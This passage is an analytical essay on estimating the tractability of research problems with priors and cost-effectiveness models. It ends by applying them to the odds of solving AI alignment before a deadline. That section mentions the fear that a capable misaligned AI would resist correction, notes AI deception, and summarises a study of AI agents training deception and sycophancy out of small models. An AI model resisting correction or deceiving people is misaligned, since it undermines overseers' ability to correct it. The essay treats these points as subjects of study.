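Choosing y also undermines the claim of ignorance that justified the prior. Limits of 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years become 1,200 and 12,000,000 in researcher-months. Someone who knew nothing about the scale of the problem would have no reason to prefer either pair of numbers, whatever the unit. Anyone who can set a limit therefore knows, or claims to know, something about how hard the problem is.

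### A limit that nobody can justify

Cosmologists lack a natural lower limit for the tensor-to-scalar ratio, r, just as a funder lacks a natural upper limit for difficulty. Their theories allow for gravitational waves in the early universe, and r measures how much of its unevenness took this form. Observations by the Planck satellite show only that r is small, so it might be 0.01, a billionth, or zero.

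Hergt, Handley and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio r and neutrino masses m_ν*, compared the standard model of the universe, in which r is zero, with an extended model in which r can vary. On the same data, the odds were about 20 to 1 against the extended model with a uniform prior on r between 0 and 1, but about even with a logarithmic prior. The uniform prior put about 94 per cent of its probability on values above 0.06, most of which the data rule out, and this lowered the extended model's odds. A logarithmic prior from 0.00001 to 1 puts only about a quarter of its probability there.

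The lower limit of the logarithmic prior also affects another result that cosmologists often report, the value that r has a 95 per cent chance of being below. Hergt and colleagues warn that this value falls when the lower limit falls. As a simplified example, suppose that, given the data, the probability is spread evenly on the logarithmic axis from the lower limit up to r = 0.063. If the lower limit is 0.00001, the 95 per cent bound is about 0.041. If it is a ten-billionth, the bound is about 0.023, nearly half as large, even though the data are the same.

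Hergt and colleagues nevertheless think the problem is smaller than commonly assumed. Moving the lower limit by five orders of magnitude barely changed the comparison between the two models, because an extremely small r fits the data essentially as well as zero does. They also suggest reporting the value of r at which the probability drops, which is about 0.06 under every prior they tried.

Only part of this reassurance applies to research. An enormously difficult problem looks the same as an impossible one, so comparing "soluble" with "impossible" corresponds to their comparison between models. The table assumes that the lower limit is 100 researcher-years and that the problem is still unsolved after 10,000.

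| Upper limit (researcher-years) | Probability of this much failure if the problem is soluble | Chance of success in the next doubling if the problem is soluble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 15% |
| 100 million | 67% | 7.5% |
| 1 trillion | 80% | 3.8% |

As the limit rises, the middle column approaches 100 per cent, which is the probability of failure if the problem is impossible. Failure therefore becomes weaker evidence of impossibility, and the comparison stabilises. But the last column, which a funder needs when choosing a grant, keeps falling towards zero.

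### Invariance arguments for the logarithm

The best-known defence of the logarithmic scale comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*. He began by requiring that two people with the same information assign the same prior probabilities. One way to apply this requirement is to pick the prior with the highest entropy, but Jaynes conceded that for continuous quantities the answer depends on the choice of measure. He proposed to remove this ambiguity by finding the changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one, and requiring the prior to stay the same under them.

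For difficulty, the change is one of units. The earlier argument from units required only that the prior keep its shape. Jaynes's requirement is stricter, because the same event must also have the same probability in every unit. If f(D) is the probability density and a is the factor between two units, then:

f(D) = a × f(aD)

The only solution is f(D) = c/D for some constant c, which is the log-uniform prior.

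The argument from units leaves the shape parameter α open, as Cotton-Barratt did. Since c/D has an infinite total, the constant c has no meaning by itself, and only the ratio between the probabilities of two ranges matters. A change of units leaves such ratios the same under every power law, including the uniform prior. For example, someone who thinks a difficulty of 100 to 200 researcher-years is as likely as one of 200 to 300 will think the same after converting to researcher-months.

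The log-uniform prior is the only one that keeps its form under changes of power as well as changes of unit. Raising D to a power changes the shape parameter α of a power law, except when α is 0, which is the log-uniform case. The log-uniform prior therefore resolves the paradox of the cubes. If edges run from 0.01 to 2 centimetres and belief is even over their logarithm, the chance of an edge of 1 centimetre or less is 87 per cent, whether calculated by length, area or volume. However, the result depends on the lower limit. If the smallest edge were 0.001 centimetres, the chance would be 91 per cent.

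The statistician Harold Jeffreys instead devised a rule that derives a prior from the probability distribution of the observations and gives the same prior however someone chooses to describe the unknown quantity. This answers the cube paradox more generally than Jaynes's argument does. But in the threshold model, a problem of known difficulty D is certain to be unsolved below D and solved at D, so there is no random variation from which the rule could derive a prior.

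It does apply if each researcher-year has the same unknown chance of success, q. Three careful attempts to represent ignorance of q then give different chances that the next doubling of effort will succeed after 100 failures. Laplace spread belief evenly over q, which gives a 50 per cent chance. Jeffreys's rule puts more of the prior near 0 and 1, which gives 29 per cent. Jaynes's symmetry argument leads to a prior proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which still has an infinite total near q = 0 after the 100 failures, so no finite amount of further work has any chance. That prior becomes usable only after at least one success and one failure, but a one-off problem ends with its first success.

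### Changing the measure of effort

The logarithm's stability under powers is useful because nobody is sure how to count effort. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work, so useful effort may grow only as headcount to the power λ, where λ is below 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many people do twice as much useful work. The logarithm of headcount to the power λ is λ times the logarithm of headcount, so a prior that is log-uniform in one measure is log-uniform in the other, and only the chance of success per doubling changes. If doubling useful effort has a 10 per cent chance of success, doubling total headcount has λ times that chance, or 5 per cent when λ is 0.5.

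This reply succeeds, with two cautions. First, the chance depends on whether the limit y is set in useful effort or in researcher-years. If y is 1,000 times the useful effort to date, the 5 per cent is right. If y is 1,000 times the researcher-years to date, doubling researcher-years has a 10 per cent chance of success whatever λ is, because the limit in useful effort is then 1,000^λ times the effort to date, or 32 times when λ is 0.5. Second, duplication depends on how many people work at once, while the models use a cumulative total. When a field grows at a steady exponential rate, cumulative useful effort is proportional to cumulative researcher-years raised to the power λ. In a field with a constant headcount, each year adds the same useful effort, so doubling the total researcher-years doubles the useful effort too.

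Adding a constant to the count of past work does change the estimate, and people often disagree about where to start counting. Suppose the upper limit is 1,000,000 researcher-years and one person counts 100 researcher-years of work on a problem so far. A second person includes 900 more from a neighbouring field. For the first, the next 100 researcher-years double the total and have a 7.5 per cent chance of success. For the second, they raise the total by a tenth and have a 1.4 per cent chance, less than a fifth as high.

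### Which errors the logarithm softens

Defenders of the box also reply that a bad guess at the upper limit does little harm, because the limit enters the formula only through its logarithm. The table starts from a case in which y is 1,000 times z and the problem is certain to be soluble, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Chance of success in the next doubling |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
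| Upper limit 1,000 times higher | 5% |
| Upper limit 100 times lower | 30% |
| Chance of a solution below the upper limit (p) is 10% instead of 100% | 1% |
| Only a 10% chance that success is possible at the present scale | 1% |
| Belief spread evenly over researcher-years | 0.1% |

The reply holds for the upper limit when that limit is far above the effort to date, because a thousandfold error in the limit then changes the chance by a factor of two. It fails when the limit is close. Lowering the limit from four times the effort to date to twice that effort raises the chance from 50 per cent to certainty.

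The estimated chance of success is proportional to p, so a tenfold error in p makes the estimate wrong by a factor of ten. The same is true of the probability that success is possible at the present scale. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the problem needs more than twice the effort to date, only the remaining 10 per cent contributes to the chance of success in the next doubling. Both probabilities are judgements made with little evidence about matters such as whether a solution exists and whether current methods are close to one. An optimist and a pessimist could easily differ about either by a factor of ten.

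Cotton-Barratt's advice to pick any convenient upper limit y and then estimate p shifts the hard judgement from y to p. In the estimate for anti-ageing medicine, p was 0.2 for a limit of 300 times the effort to date. Someone who prefers a limit of 10,000 times must raise p, because more difficulties now fall below the limit. With log-uniform beliefs p becomes 0.32, and the doubling chance stays the same. But a person who thinks of 0.2 as "a low chance of success" and keeps it for the new limit will get a lower doubling chance. The choice of y is harmless only if the person's estimates of p are consistent across limits.

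### What could replace the prior

Norton would stop using probabilities to represent complete ignorance. In his alternative, every logically possible outcome has the same support, and so does every combination of outcomes short of certainty. "Between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years" then has the same support as "between 100 and 10,000", although the second range includes the first. Probabilities cannot all be equal in this way, because the probability of a range is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Norton asks whether abandoning probabilities is too severe. For a funder it probably is, since equal support for every outcome gives no reason to choose one grant over another.

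According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the principle of indifference make a milder proposal, which is to use a range of probabilities instead of one. Someone who kept all five measures in the earlier table would put the doubling chance between 0.1 and 50 per cent. This range honestly reflects not knowing the scale, but it settles a decision only if the grant is worth making at every probability in the range, or at none.

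Records of past problems would narrow the range without requiring a choice of scale or an upper limit. Suppose a researcher finds 100 problems that were unsolved at some known level of effort, and 12 of them were solved before the effort doubled. The estimated doubling chance is 12 per cent, with a margin of about 6 points either way. The researcher has to choose the list without looking at the outcomes and include problems that are still open. The list also has to be long, because ten problems without a single success are compatible with a doubling chance of up to about 26 per cent.

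Few fields have records like this, though the metered attempts on Erdős's conjectures are a start. Deciding which past problems resemble the present one also takes judgement, but other people can test that choice by trying a different list.

The other replacement is a prior built from the ways the problem might be solved. Suppose researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years on it. They see a 20 per cent chance that the existing method will work at a total of between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years, a 50 per cent chance that a solution will need a new idea and between 10,000 and 1,000,000, and a 30 per cent chance that there is no solution. If each range is log-uniform, the next doubling of effort has a 6 per cent chance of success, all of it from the existing method. An experiment showing that the method cannot work would cut this to zero. A single log-uniform prior over the whole range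 cannot represent that result, because it does not distinguish between methods.

The researchers must still choose a scale within each range, but the choice matters less because the ranges are narrower. If they spread their belief about the existing method evenly over researcher-years instead, the next doubling would have a chance of about 2 per cent. The chances under the two scales then differ by a factor of about three, compared with 100 for the original box.

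## Whether problems differ much in tractability

Records of past problems take time to assemble, and a donor comparing twenty causes rarely has any. Such donors often instead score each problem on tractability, importance (the benefit of solving the whole problem) and neglectedness (how little effort it receives). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits this framework to Coefficient Giving and describes a more precise version that 80,000 Hours developed with the Future of Humanity Institute.

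### Three factors and their units

In everyday language the factors overlap. A neglected problem is often tractable because nobody has tried the obvious approaches, so a careless scorer may count the same fact twice. The precise version avoids this by defining the factors so that their units cancel.

| Factor | Units | Range of 80,000 Hours' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Good done per share of the problem solved | Eight orders of magnitude |
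| Tractability | Share of the problem solved per proportional increase in effort | Four orders of magnitude |
| Neglectedness | Proportional increase in effort per extra dollar | Six orders of magnitude |

The product is the good done per extra dollar. For example, suppose solving a problem is worth $100 billion, doubling the effort would solve 10 per cent of it, and people have spent $50 million so far. An extra $1 million raises effort by 2 per cent. If progress is proportional to the percentage increase in effort, the extra money solves 0.2 per cent of the problem, which is worth $200 million, or $200 per dollar.

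With logarithmic returns the answer is about $286, because the first dollars of a doubling achieve more than the last. 80,000 Hours measures tractability over a full doubling, which understates the value of the next dollar by a factor of about 1.4.

The right measure of effort depends on the problem. Malaria nets last about two years, so 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* relates their benefit to spending within a two-year period. A malaria vaccine only has to be invented once, so all past spending on it counts. Cotton-Barratt's formulas use separate variables for total effort to date (z) and annual spending (R).

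### The value of bringing research forward

Cotton-Barratt first considers a funder who expects to be the only one funding the research. This funder can spend an extra dollar on it now or in a year. Total research by the end of next year is the same either way, so the two choices differ only in the year in between.

Under the box model, a dollar spent now has a chance k/z of bringing the solution this year, where k = p/ln(y/z). If it does, the world gains B, the benefit of having the solution for one year. A dollar saved earns interest at a rate i. The comparison is therefore:

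Value of research now = kB/z, against i for waiting

Spending is optimal when the two are equal, at z = kB/i. Suppose i is 3 per cent and the funder gives an even chance of success within 1,000 times the effort to date. Then k is about 1/14, which Cotton-Barratt rounds to 1/15, and total spending should be about twice the annual benefit. With a two-thirds chance of success within 100 times the effort to date, total spending should be nearly five times the annual benefit, though he gives four. If the benefit grows at the rate i, total spending must grow at the same rate, which requires an annual budget of about kB.

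This short comparison relies on two assumptions. The first is that research can be moved freely from one year to the next, though people are harder to move than money. The second is that the value of extra research changes smoothly over time and has a single peak. Otherwise, the funder would have to compare this year with every later year, not just the next one.

In the formula, B is importance, 1/z is neglectedness and k is tractability. Cotton-Barratt thought k would matter least, because difficulty enters only through a logarithm. He called this fortunate, since difficulty is also the input that takes the most guesswork.

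### When other people are also paying

Most donors join a field that others already fund. An extra dollar then permanently raises the field's cumulative spending and brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is annual spending in the year the solution arrives. If R is $5 billion, that is about six thousandths of a second.

To turn this into a value, Cotton-Barratt assumes that other people's funding doesn't respond to the extra dollar, that this funding grows at a constant rate f and has done so in the past, and that the present value of a year's benefit is the same whenever that year comes. The last assumption is plausible if the benefit grows with the economy fast enough to cancel the discount rate.

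Total effort then also grows at the rate f, so it takes about ln(y/z)/f years to rise from z to y. Under the box model, each of those years has the same chance of success, pf/ln(y/z). A solution in year n gains B divided by spending in that year. Because spending grows, these gains shrink each year, and over a long period they add up to about B/(Rf), where R is now today's annual spending. Multiplying the yearly chance by this sum cancels f:

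Value of an extra dollar = Bp / (R ln(y/z))

Faster growth brings success sooner, but a dollar given today then moves the date of success by less. If the upper limit y is nearby, we must multiply the result by 1 − z/y, which lowers it by 1 per cent if y is 100 times z and by 10 per cent if y is 10 times z.

Solving a problem sooner also frees money that others would have kept spending on it. Cotton-Barratt values this at pVf/(i ln(y/z)) per dollar, where V is how useful that money is when others spend it. He suggests V = 0.8 for a malaria vaccine. He expects this term to matter mainly when a solution is close, and rarely to change the answer by more than a factor of two.

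### The fusion estimate

As an example, Cotton-Barratt supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on nuclear fusion, that success would bring $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of success by the time total effort reaches 100 times its present level. The value of an extra dollar is then 0.5 × 1,000/(5 × ln 100), or about $22. He concludes that the world may be significantly underinvesting in fusion, and that a calculation with better-researched numbers might be justified.

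The formula for a single funder gives a similar answer. If spending has grown by 3 per cent a year, it totals about $170 billion so far. Bringing a dollar of research forward by a year is then worth about 65 cents, against 3 cents of interest, again a ratio of about 22. If V is 0.8 and funding grows at the interest rate, the freed money adds only 9 cents to the $22.

The table changes one input at a time.

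| Change | Value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $22 |
| Annual benefit is $100 billion | $2.20 |
| Annual spending is $50 billion | $2.20 |
| Chance of success within 100 times the effort is 5% | $2.20 |
| Even chance of success within 10 times the effort | $43 |
| Even chance of success within 1,000 times the effort | $14 |
| Even chance of success within 1,000,000 times the effort | $7.20 |

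Errors in the upper limit again matter much less than errors in the other inputs. Moderate errors in several inputs also multiply. If the benefit and the chance of success are each three times too high and the spending is three times too low, the true value is 80 cents, which no longer justifies more funding.

Changing the assumptions alters the estimate about as much as Cotton-Barratt expected, by a factor of two or three in most cases. For example, if the present value of a year's benefit falls by 3 per cent a year and funding grows by 3 per cent, the estimate halves to $11. He was less sure how other funders would respond. Extra money might attract more funding in the medium term but displace some in the long term, as others see fewer good opportunities left.

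One departure has a larger effect. If spending stayed at $5 billion a year forever, the formula would become Bp/R, or $100 per dollar. But cumulative spending would take over 3,000 years to reach the upper limit, and the estimate would give benefits in the last of those years the same weight as benefits next year.

Multiplying averages can also go wrong when the inputs depend on one another. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes a box that holds one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being solved in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying them gives about $250, but the true expected prize is less than $1. An estimate for fusion would have the same problem if the designs most likely to work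 also produced the most expensive electricity.

### Kwa's hundredfold range

In a 2022 forum post, cited earlier for the smoothness condition in the case from ignorance, Thomas Kwa turned Cotton-Barratt's remark about tractability into a rule. He imagines two people who agree that cause A is 300 times bigger than cause B, but one wants to give B a third as much money as A because A might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks this claim about tractability is much stronger than it sounds.

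Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10 per cent chance of being solved by one doubling of effort. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling adds 1 per cent, and it takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, to reach 10 per cent. Kwa thinks most problems that are soluble in theory are easier than that. He expects that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have far better than a 10 per cent chance of starting a Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis. A single doubling solves a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such opportunities are rare among problems that are also big and neglected. Most problems worth considering therefore have between a 1 and 100 per cent chance of being solved per doubling.

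80,000 Hours' scale goes 100 times lower. The last column of the table assumes that every doubling adds the same share.

| 80,000 Hours' score | Solved by one doubling | Solved by 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Kwa's range covers the top three rows. It also matches the examples 80,000 Hours gave when it replaced an older qualitative score with this measure. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a doubling might remove 10 to 100 per cent of the damage done by an easy problem, but only 1 per cent of that done by a slow one.

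In the box model, a problem could plausibly fall below the range only if p, the probability that it is soluble, is low. If a problem is certainly soluble, the 10 per cent baseline corresponds to an upper limit about 1,000 times the effort to date. Reducing the chance of solving the problem with a doubling of effort to 1 per cent would require an upper limit of about 10^30 times the effort to date, which nobody could seriously propose. A soluble problem therefore does not become very intractable just because it might be very hard. But the chance falls in proportion to p, so a p of 10 per cent cuts the baseline to 1 per cent. Kwa's lower bound is therefore a judgement that p is at least about 10 per cent for most problems people consider.

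One commenter tried to refute Kwa but ended up persuaded. The intended counterexample was a high school student facing mathematical problems that take from 10 hours (squaring an 18-digit number by hand) to 100,000 hours (a research question far ahead of its time). If the student has worked for one hour and spreads belief about the total hours needed evenly over orders of magnitude up to some limit, the chance of success in the next doubling of work is 30 per cent with a limit of 10 hours and 6 per cent with a limit of 100,000. Tractability therefore differs only fivefold, although the limits differ ten-thousandfold.

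### What the range leaves out

Another commenter asked whether Kwa had assumed his conclusion by starting from logarithmic returns. Kwa answered that his assumption is about one problem as effort grows, while his conclusion compares different problems. That is fair, but logarithmic returns alone do not produce a narrow range, since a problem with such returns could gain only 0.001 per cent from each doubling of effort. The narrow range comes from Kwa's judgement about what 1,000 times the effort would achieve, which he supports mainly with examples. For Mars, he cites Elon Musk's view that three launches a day of the Starship rocket would be enough for a self-sustaining colony, which was less than 1,000 times the launch capacity of the time. Colonising Mars has a fairly definite plan, so the example is weak evidence about problems without one.

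How people define a problem also affects its tractability. Fewer than 10 per cent of the world's people are undernourished, but people don't describe world hunger as more than 90 per cent solved. As one reader of Kwa's post pointed out, people tend to redefine a problem so that most of it is still unsolved. If 9 per cent of people are hungry and doubling the effort would feed a tenth of them, tractability is 10 per cent measured against the hungry and 0.9 per cent measured against everyone. The choice of definition doesn't change the value per dollar, because importance changes by the same factor in the opposite direction, but it does explain some of the similarity in tractability between problems.

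The rule can be exploited in the other direction. *ITN 201*, a later forum post on mistakes in such estimates, accepts Kwa's basic argument but warns against using it on broad or vague problems. Suppose a project would vaccinate 100 people, and someone redefines the problem to include another 100,000 who live in a war zone and are almost impossible to reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold. The money still reaches the same 100 people, so the true tractability falls about a thousandfold too. A person who applies Kwa's rule will cut it by a factor of 100 at most, so the project will look at least ten times better than before.

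*ITN 201* also warns against measuring a problem's importance broadly but the effort spent on it narrowly. For example, better decisions by governments and companies would be enormously valuable, and few people work on "improving institutional decision-making" under that name, but many others help institutions make better decisions.

80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, and lowers the tractability score to allow for indirect effort. Its example is ageing, where most progress probably comes from general biomedical research. This practice can put a problem outside Kwa's range. Suppose that doubling all relevant effort would solve 10 per cent of a problem, but direct effort is 1 per cent of the total. Doubling direct effort then raises the total by 1 per cent and solves about 0.14 per cent of the problem. The two scales may therefore differ partly because they count different kinds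 of effort.

The rule can also fail when the cost is known, as in the earlier example of the COVID-19 vaccine. The commenter who raised that case added that early work is often valuable because it attracts later spending, which may make returns roughly logarithmic again. This hardly applied to COVID-19, because large sums were coming whatever the first $2 million achieved. Kwa accepts that returns aren't always logarithmic, and gives the example of clearing a pile of rubbish from a garden, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. For problems like this, he would drop neglectedness and ask what share of the problem each dollar solves.

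The rule is harder to apply to very neglected fields. One reader had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for a prize competition, and could not find any organisation to fund. The same reader cited air pollution in China, where regulations on foreign funding might prevent a donor from spending anything on a brilliant idea. Money could create new organisations over time, but the reader doubted that the gains would be logarithmic. If that is right, high neglectedness often comes with low tractability, and multiplying the two as though they were independent overstates the case for the most neglected fields.

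80,000 Hours makes some allowance for this. Its career guide calls logarithmic returns the most plausible pattern for broad areas, but says returns may increase while fewer than 100 people work on an issue. Its scoring method assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. This minimum also keeps kB/z from becoming infinite when z is zero.

Kwa's last exception is a problem with no plan of attack. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have been worth any sum of money: "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack." Teleportation may contradict the laws of physics. Even if it doesn't, we can't tell from present theories how to do it, so one more researcher might be best employed in another branch of physics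 that could one day lead to a better theory.

How common such cases are depends on which problems people consider. One commenter thought that most global health programmes that donors take seriously do fall within a hundredfold range, but only because donors look for evidence, and programmes with evidence are already solving part of the problem. Attempts to steer human culture over the very long term are not filtered this way. The commenter guessed that their tractability might vary by at least six orders of magnitude, and that many have less than a one in a million chance of solving a tenth of the problem. Another reader noted that even the sign of tractability can be uncertain, because the lives of wild animals are so poorly understood that nobody knows whether a given intervention helps or harms them on balance.

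With these exceptions, Kwa's rule applies only to problems that are probably solvable, that have some plan of attack, and for which all the relevant effort has been counted. The rule is still useful for the argument he began with, because someone who says that A is 100 times less tractable than B has to say which condition A fails, or why B is unusually easy.

### Halstead's criticism of the framework

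In 2019 John Halstead, writing about the research of the charity adviser Founders Pledge, questioned whether the three factors are worth estimating. The factors multiply to give cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar, which is what donors care about. Anyone who can estimate cost-effectiveness directly doesn't need to know how neglected the problem is.

One of his examples comes from the development economist Lant Pritchett. A programme that helps very poor households returned about $1.70 for each dollar spent. Pritchett estimated that all the world's economists cost about $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over 50 years. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion of extra output, so if the economists had made that change 4 percentage points more likely, they would have done more good per dollar than the programme. The calculation doesn't depend on the scale of world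 poverty or how neglected economics is.

But it does measure the average value of 50 years of economics. Under logarithmic returns, the next economist adds less than the average. Estimating how much less requires knowing the total effort so far, a figure Halstead wanted to avoid using.

Another of his examples, an asteroid defence system, avoids this difficulty because the planner is pricing a specific project instead of guessing how hard an unsolved problem is. Jason Matheny estimated that a $20 billion system would save lives at $2.50 each. 80,000 Hours also recommends direct estimates where data exist, and reserves the three factors for cases such as original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take.

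A commenter defended the factors on similar grounds, arguing that it is hard to guess how much good $1,000 would do in a new research field. It is easier to ask how valuable a solution would be, how much of the problem doubling the spending would solve and how much people already spend, and to check each answer separately. Cotton-Barratt's model supports this defence, because the chance that a doubling solves the problem is the one quantity people can still estimate without knowing the problem's scale.

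Halstead proposed keeping a version of the framework that defines tractability as the share of the problem solved per extra dollar, with neglectedness as one of its causes. A donor would first rank problems by the ratio of importance to effort, and then ask whether political opposition, weak incentives or the need for coordination could overturn the ranking. If Kwa is right, they seldom will when two problems' ratios differ by more than a factor of 100. Halstead's method is less precise than adding up scores, and he thought that appropriate for a quick comparison. For decisions involving tens of millions of dollars, he wanted a detailed study of what the money would do.

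Another commenter pointed out that the ratio of importance to effort, which Halstead uses to rank problems, is infinite for a single poor person who receives no aid, even if helping that person is no more cost-effective than helping anyone else in poverty. Halstead replied that this was an edge case, and that price elasticity of demand also breaks down at extremes without becoming useless.

According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder offer a more general repair, replacing the third factor, neglectedness, with leverage, which describes how existing work affects the value of additional work. Their version also covers problems with constant or increasing returns, such as Kwa's pile of rubbish. The original still suits problems with diminishing returns, especially logarithmic ones.

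## The probability of solving alignment by a deadline

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what people want. When funders compare causes, they usually treat a late solution as worth less than an early one but still worth having, whereas a late solution to alignment may be worth nothing. Many researchers fear that a badly aligned system far more capable than people would resist correction, so they want a solution before anyone builds a system that capable. In the threshold model, alignment is solved by that deadline if Z, the total effort by then, reaches the difficulty D.

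The box model gives the chance of this, with p again as the chance that effort y or less would be enough:

Chance of success by the deadline = p × ln(Z/z) / ln(y/z)

The table shows the result if p is 1, meaning that effort y would certainly be enough.

| Effort by the deadline (Z/z) | y/z = 100 | y/z = 10,000 | y/z = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the effort to date | 24% | 12% | 8% |
| 10 times | 50% | 25% | 17% |
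| 100 times | 100% | 50% | 33% |

Few people are that confident. The next table uses p = 0.8 for someone who thinks alignment is probably solvable and p = 0.3 for someone who suspects it is not.

| p | Effort by the deadline (Z/z) | y/z = 100 | y/z = 10,000 | y/z = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 times | 19% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 10 times | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 100 times | 80% | 40% | 27% |
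| 0.3 | 3 times | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 15% | 7.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 100 times | 30% | 15% | 10% |

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured p or y for alignment, and changing y means reconsidering p. Only z has records that can be counted.

### How much work people have done

In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time at technical AI safety organisations, roughly twice as many as in 2022. That number has grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2010. If it had always grown at that rate, the total effort so far would be about 3,100 researcher-years.

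That count leaves out many people, such as academics who study alignment and language-model researchers who spend part of their time on safety. Broader estimates of all the work since 2001 range from about 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years, with a middle value near 10,000. These are rough calculations made with the help of chatbots, whose answers differed considerably.

The uncertainty about z matters much more for the chance that a fixed amount of extra research succeeds than for the chance that the next doubling of effort does. Suppose the upper limit is 100 million researcher-years and p is 1. The next doubling has a 6.8 per cent chance of success if z is 3,600 and an 8.4 per cent chance if z is 27,000. But an extra 10,000 researcher-years has a 13 per cent chance if z is 3,600 and a 4 per cent chance if z is 27,000, because it nearly quadruples the smaller total and adds only about a third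 to the larger one.

If total effort grows by 21 per cent a year, it will be 2.6 times its present level in five years and 6.7 times in ten. With p at 0.8 and y at 10,000 times z, the chance of success is 8 per cent within five years and 17 per cent within ten. At this rate, total effort would take 12 years to reach ten times its present level and 24 years to reach 100 times, so the lower rows of the tables apply only if the deadline is distant or growth is much faster.

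### What an extra year buys

As in the calculation of an extra dollar's value, each year has the same chance of bringing the solution if total effort grows at a constant rate f. Moving the deadline back by a year adds that chance:

Gain from one more year = p × f / ln(y/z)

In the table, y/z is 10,000. The rate f is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so it is 0.69 when effort doubles every year.

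| Yearly growth of total effort | f | Gain per year if p is 1 (points) | Gain per year if p is 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.19 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

The gain is smaller if annual effort stops growing. Suppose total effort has doubled every year, so the latest year's work is half of it, and the field then does that same amount of work each year. With p at 1, the next three years add 4.4, 3.1 and 2.4 points.

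In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers use the time to advance alignment. With p at 0.8, the formula puts the gain from two extra years at about 12 points if effort doubles yearly, but at about 3 points if effort grows by 21 per cent a year, which is hard to describe as a great reduction in risk.

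Amodei, however, thinks some years are more useful for alignment research than others. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He says researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

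In the model, this means much of the early work should not count towards z. If only the last two years of research produced anything relevant, the effort to date is about a third of the full total, and new work increases it by a much larger proportion. With y unchanged, two extra years then add 7 points instead of 3. Amodei's claim is therefore more plausible to someone who discounts the older research, but that person must also accept that the field has barely begun.

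A slowdown also has to leave alignment research running at full speed, which it may not do if researchers depend on ever better models. More money and recruitment could partly substitute for a slowdown. If the field's annual effort grew by 50 per cent a year for five years instead of 21 per cent, its cumulative effort would reach 4.1 times the present level instead of 2.6. This would have the same effect as moving the deadline back by 2.4 years. There seem to be enough candidates for some expansion, since applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose from 460 in summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later.

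The delay offered so far is much shorter than a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. As a first small step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable models.

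The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day waiting period wholly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models would come after rapid self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days make 12 weeks. At 21 per cent growth and a p of 0.8, 12 weeks add about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment. This assumes that each wait delays the deadline by its full length, which is unlikely while older models and other companies continue the same research. Amodei presents the waiting period as an experiment, so its length is weak evidence of how long later ones might be.

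### AI researchers as a multiplier

The growth rates above count only people, but AI agents can now do some alignment research. The simplest way to include them is to multiply all human effort after today by a factor m. The results below assume a deadline five years away, 21 per cent growth, a p of 0.8 and a y/z of 10,000.

| Multiplier on future work (m) | Effort by the deadline (Z/z) | Chance of success |
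|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 17 | 25% |
| 100 | 160 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 64% |

Each further tenfold increase in m adds about 20 percentage points to the probability, so a large multiplier raises it far more than a year or two of delay does. The estimated gain depends on how large a multiplier the evidence supports.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, a task that normally takes human researchers. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, run it for about 30 minutes on one chip and score the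 trained model on three to five benchmarks. Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement was real.

For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to each spend up to eight hours devising a method, covering seven of the ten behaviours in total. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

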